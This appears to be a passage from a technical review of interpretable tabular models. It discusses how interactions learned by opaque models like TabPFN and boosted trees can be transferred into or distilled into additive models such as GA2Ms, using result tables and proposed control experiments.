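Jia and colleagues used synthetic data to check that TabPFN learns interactions. In one set of tests, the outcome was a sum of a few Fourier terms, each involving up to three yes-or-no features. They varied the size of the training set from 20 to 500 examples, changed the amount of noise, and in one test hid up to three terms among 32,768 possible ones. TabPFN predicted well in all these settings. In another set of tests, the labels came from a decision tree with up to ten levels, and TabPFN reproduced them more accurately than an EBM did.

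Predicting such functions usually requires learning their interactions, so these are reasonable tests of the teacher, but they do not test whether SPEX extracts the right interactions from it.

On real regression datasets, TabPFN kept some of its advantage. In a ranking of six models by absolute error, TabPFN had a mean rank of 1.63, an EBM with four interaction terms from TabDistill had 2.26, and boosted trees had 3.30. The ranking did not include an EBM without those terms, so it doesn't show how much of the gap the terms closed. How the additive model fits its terms clearly mattered, since PyGAM, another additive model, was given the same four interactions and had a mean rank of 4.65, behind linear regression at 4.33.

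### Keeping the teacher's own tables

In the experiments so far, the recipient learned the shape of each term from the data. Gao and Sun copied more from their teacher, a boosted-tree model. For each selected pair, they took the teacher's interaction table, froze it and added it to an additive model. They fitted only one number per pair, which scales the whole table.

The results below are for the French motor-insurance data, with about 184,000 policies per model. Poisson deviance measures the error in predicted claim counts.

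| Model | Poisson deviance | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.3128 | 0% |
| With the 12 strongest pairs | 0.3102 | 36% |
| With 12 pairs chosen by LENS | 0.3095 | 45% |
| With all 36 pairs | 0.3091 | about 50% |
| Boosted trees | 0.3055 | 100% |

The number of selected pairs is an average over five random splits. LENS selected the pairs that a second model reproduced, and these achieved 90% of the improvement from using all 36. But all 36 closed only half of the gap to the boosted trees. Higher-order interactions may account for some of the rest. Gao and Sun also note that a GA2M would refit the shape of each term, so it might close more of the gap with the same pairs.

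With only 20,000 policies per model, the boosted trees had a higher deviance (0.3175) than the additive model (0.3159). Adding only the interactions that LENS kept lowered the additive model's deviance to 0.3132, compared with 0.3143 when all 36 were added. The boosted trees had therefore learned some useful interactions, but noise outweighed them in the full model.

On two credit datasets, the boosted trees were no better than the additive model, so there was little accuracy to recover. Adding the few pairs that LENS kept did not change the log-loss on one dataset and reduced it from 0.4312 to 0.4303 on the other. Adding all 253 pairs raised the log-loss on both, from 0.551 to 0.592 and from 0.431 to 0.442.

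### Training on the network's predictions

A readable model that fits its terms to the data can become more accurate by correcting the network's mistakes. To learn how the network itself behaves, researchers can instead train the readable model on the network's predictions. This is called distillation, and the resulting model is called a surrogate.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained additive surrogates on the outputs of networks with two hidden layers. They reported how well each surrogate matched the network and, separately, how well it predicted the real outcomes:

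| Dataset | Typical disagreement with the network | Performance on the real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | error 0.98 |
| Loan scores | 1.74 | error 2.35 |
| Magic | 1.78 (log-odds) | AUC 0.908 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 (log-odds) | AUC 0.822 |
| FICO credit | 0.15 (log-odds) | AUC 0.794 |

Most of their surrogates, including these, had only main effects. Such a surrogate captures the part of an interaction that main effects can imitate, and the rest becomes disagreement with the network. On the bike data, the surrogate differed from the network almost as much as it differed from the real outcomes. If the network's own errors were unrelated to this disagreement, the disagreement would account for 88% of the surrogate's squared error. A likely cause is the missing interaction between hour and working day.

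A surrogate can be accurate and still agree poorly with the network. On the Magic data, the surrogate separated the two classes well, but its log-odds typically differed from the network's by 1.78, enough to change a probability of 50% to 86%. On the credit data, the typical difference would change 50% only to about 54%, so interactions probably had little effect on that network's predictions.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate reflects the network or only the data. They trained a network on medical measurements grouped into ranges, such as normal and high, then gave the surrogate the original ungrouped values. The surrogate's curves still had steps at the edges of the ranges, which it could have learned only from the network's predictions. To test interactions in a similar way, researchers could train a network with a known artificial interaction and check whether the surrogate's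 pair term reproduces it.

A later method adds pair terms to the surrogate. In *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023) select pairs with Archipelago and fit two GA2Ms of the same form, one to real outcomes and one to an opaque model's predictions. Comparing the two sets of curves and heat maps shows where the opaque model departs from the patterns in the data. The researchers report that the surrogate closely approximated the networks they studied.

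Such a comparison is better evidence of how a network uses an interaction than accuracy alone. But even close agreement does not prove that the same features interact in both models, because one model can use a feature where the other uses a correlated one. To check this, a researcher could compute each feature pair's interaction table in both models and compare the two tables cell by cell, as LENS does for two models of the same kind. Jia and colleagues, Tsang and colleagues, and Enouen and Liu did not compare the recipient with its teacher this way.

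### Random terms as a control

Extra terms can improve a model even if nobody chooses them carefully. In the 2013 experiments of Lou and colleagues, random pairs gave most of the improvement that FAST did on the Pole data. Crediting a gain to a teacher's interactions therefore requires comparing them with the same number of random terms of the same order.

None of the transfer experiments described here included this control. Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST and RuleFit, and Gao and Sun compared their lists with equally long lists of the strongest pairs. These comparisons test whether one selection method is better than another, but not how much any list improves on chance.

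The control would be especially useful for TabDistill because its datasets have so few features. Nine features form 36 pairs, and eight different three-way terms chosen at random would contain about half of those pairs on average. Random terms might therefore produce much of the improvement.

### How close GA2Ms come to opaque models

Instead of copying another model, a GA2M can learn its terms directly from the data. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, compared four GA2Ms with six purely additive models and three opaque ones. The best result of each type was:

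| Dataset | Purely additive | GA2M | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing (error) | 0.558 | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Year (squared error) | 85.09 | 79.01 | 76.21 |
| MIMIC-II (AUC) | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| MIMIC-III (AUC) | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Income (AUC) | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Credit (AUC) | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.981 |

On the four classification datasets, the best GA2M either beat the best opaque model or came within 0.003 of it. On the other two datasets, pair terms closed about 70% of the gap. However, these GA2Ms may need a term for nearly every pair, so their accuracy is not evidence that a short list of pairs would do as well.

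Xiong and colleagues' own model came even closer on the two regression datasets, with errors of 0.451 and 78.66. It computes one contribution per feature by mixing several curves, and the other features determine the mix. Interactions therefore affect its predictions but have no separate terms.

A much larger comparison had similar results. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a GA2M from smooth curves and their products, with a term for every pair of features. They tested it on 300 datasets without tuning its settings. It ranked 11th of 29 models for regression and 7th of 32 for both two-class and multi-class problems.

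### Regions without training data

A recipient can agree with its teacher wherever there are data and still differ from it elsewhere. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their GA2M in regions without training data by removing a connected region from the middle of each dataset, training on the rest and testing on the removed part. A search algorithm chose regions where a simple model, usually one that averages the nearest examples, predicted badly.

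In the final comparison, R² fell less for the GA2M than for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, on 18 of 22 datasets. Across all 22, the GA2M's fall was smaller by 0.25 on average, but two datasets account for most of that average, and the median difference was 0.12.

Smoothness alone may explain this advantage, which Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute to the structure of GA2Ms. Boosted trees make flat predictions across a gap in the data, while smooth curves can continue a trend. The choice of regions may also have favoured the GA2M, since trees and nearest-neighbour models both predict by averaging nearby examples and may fail in the same places. Testing a smooth neural network on the same regions would help separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of explicit terms.
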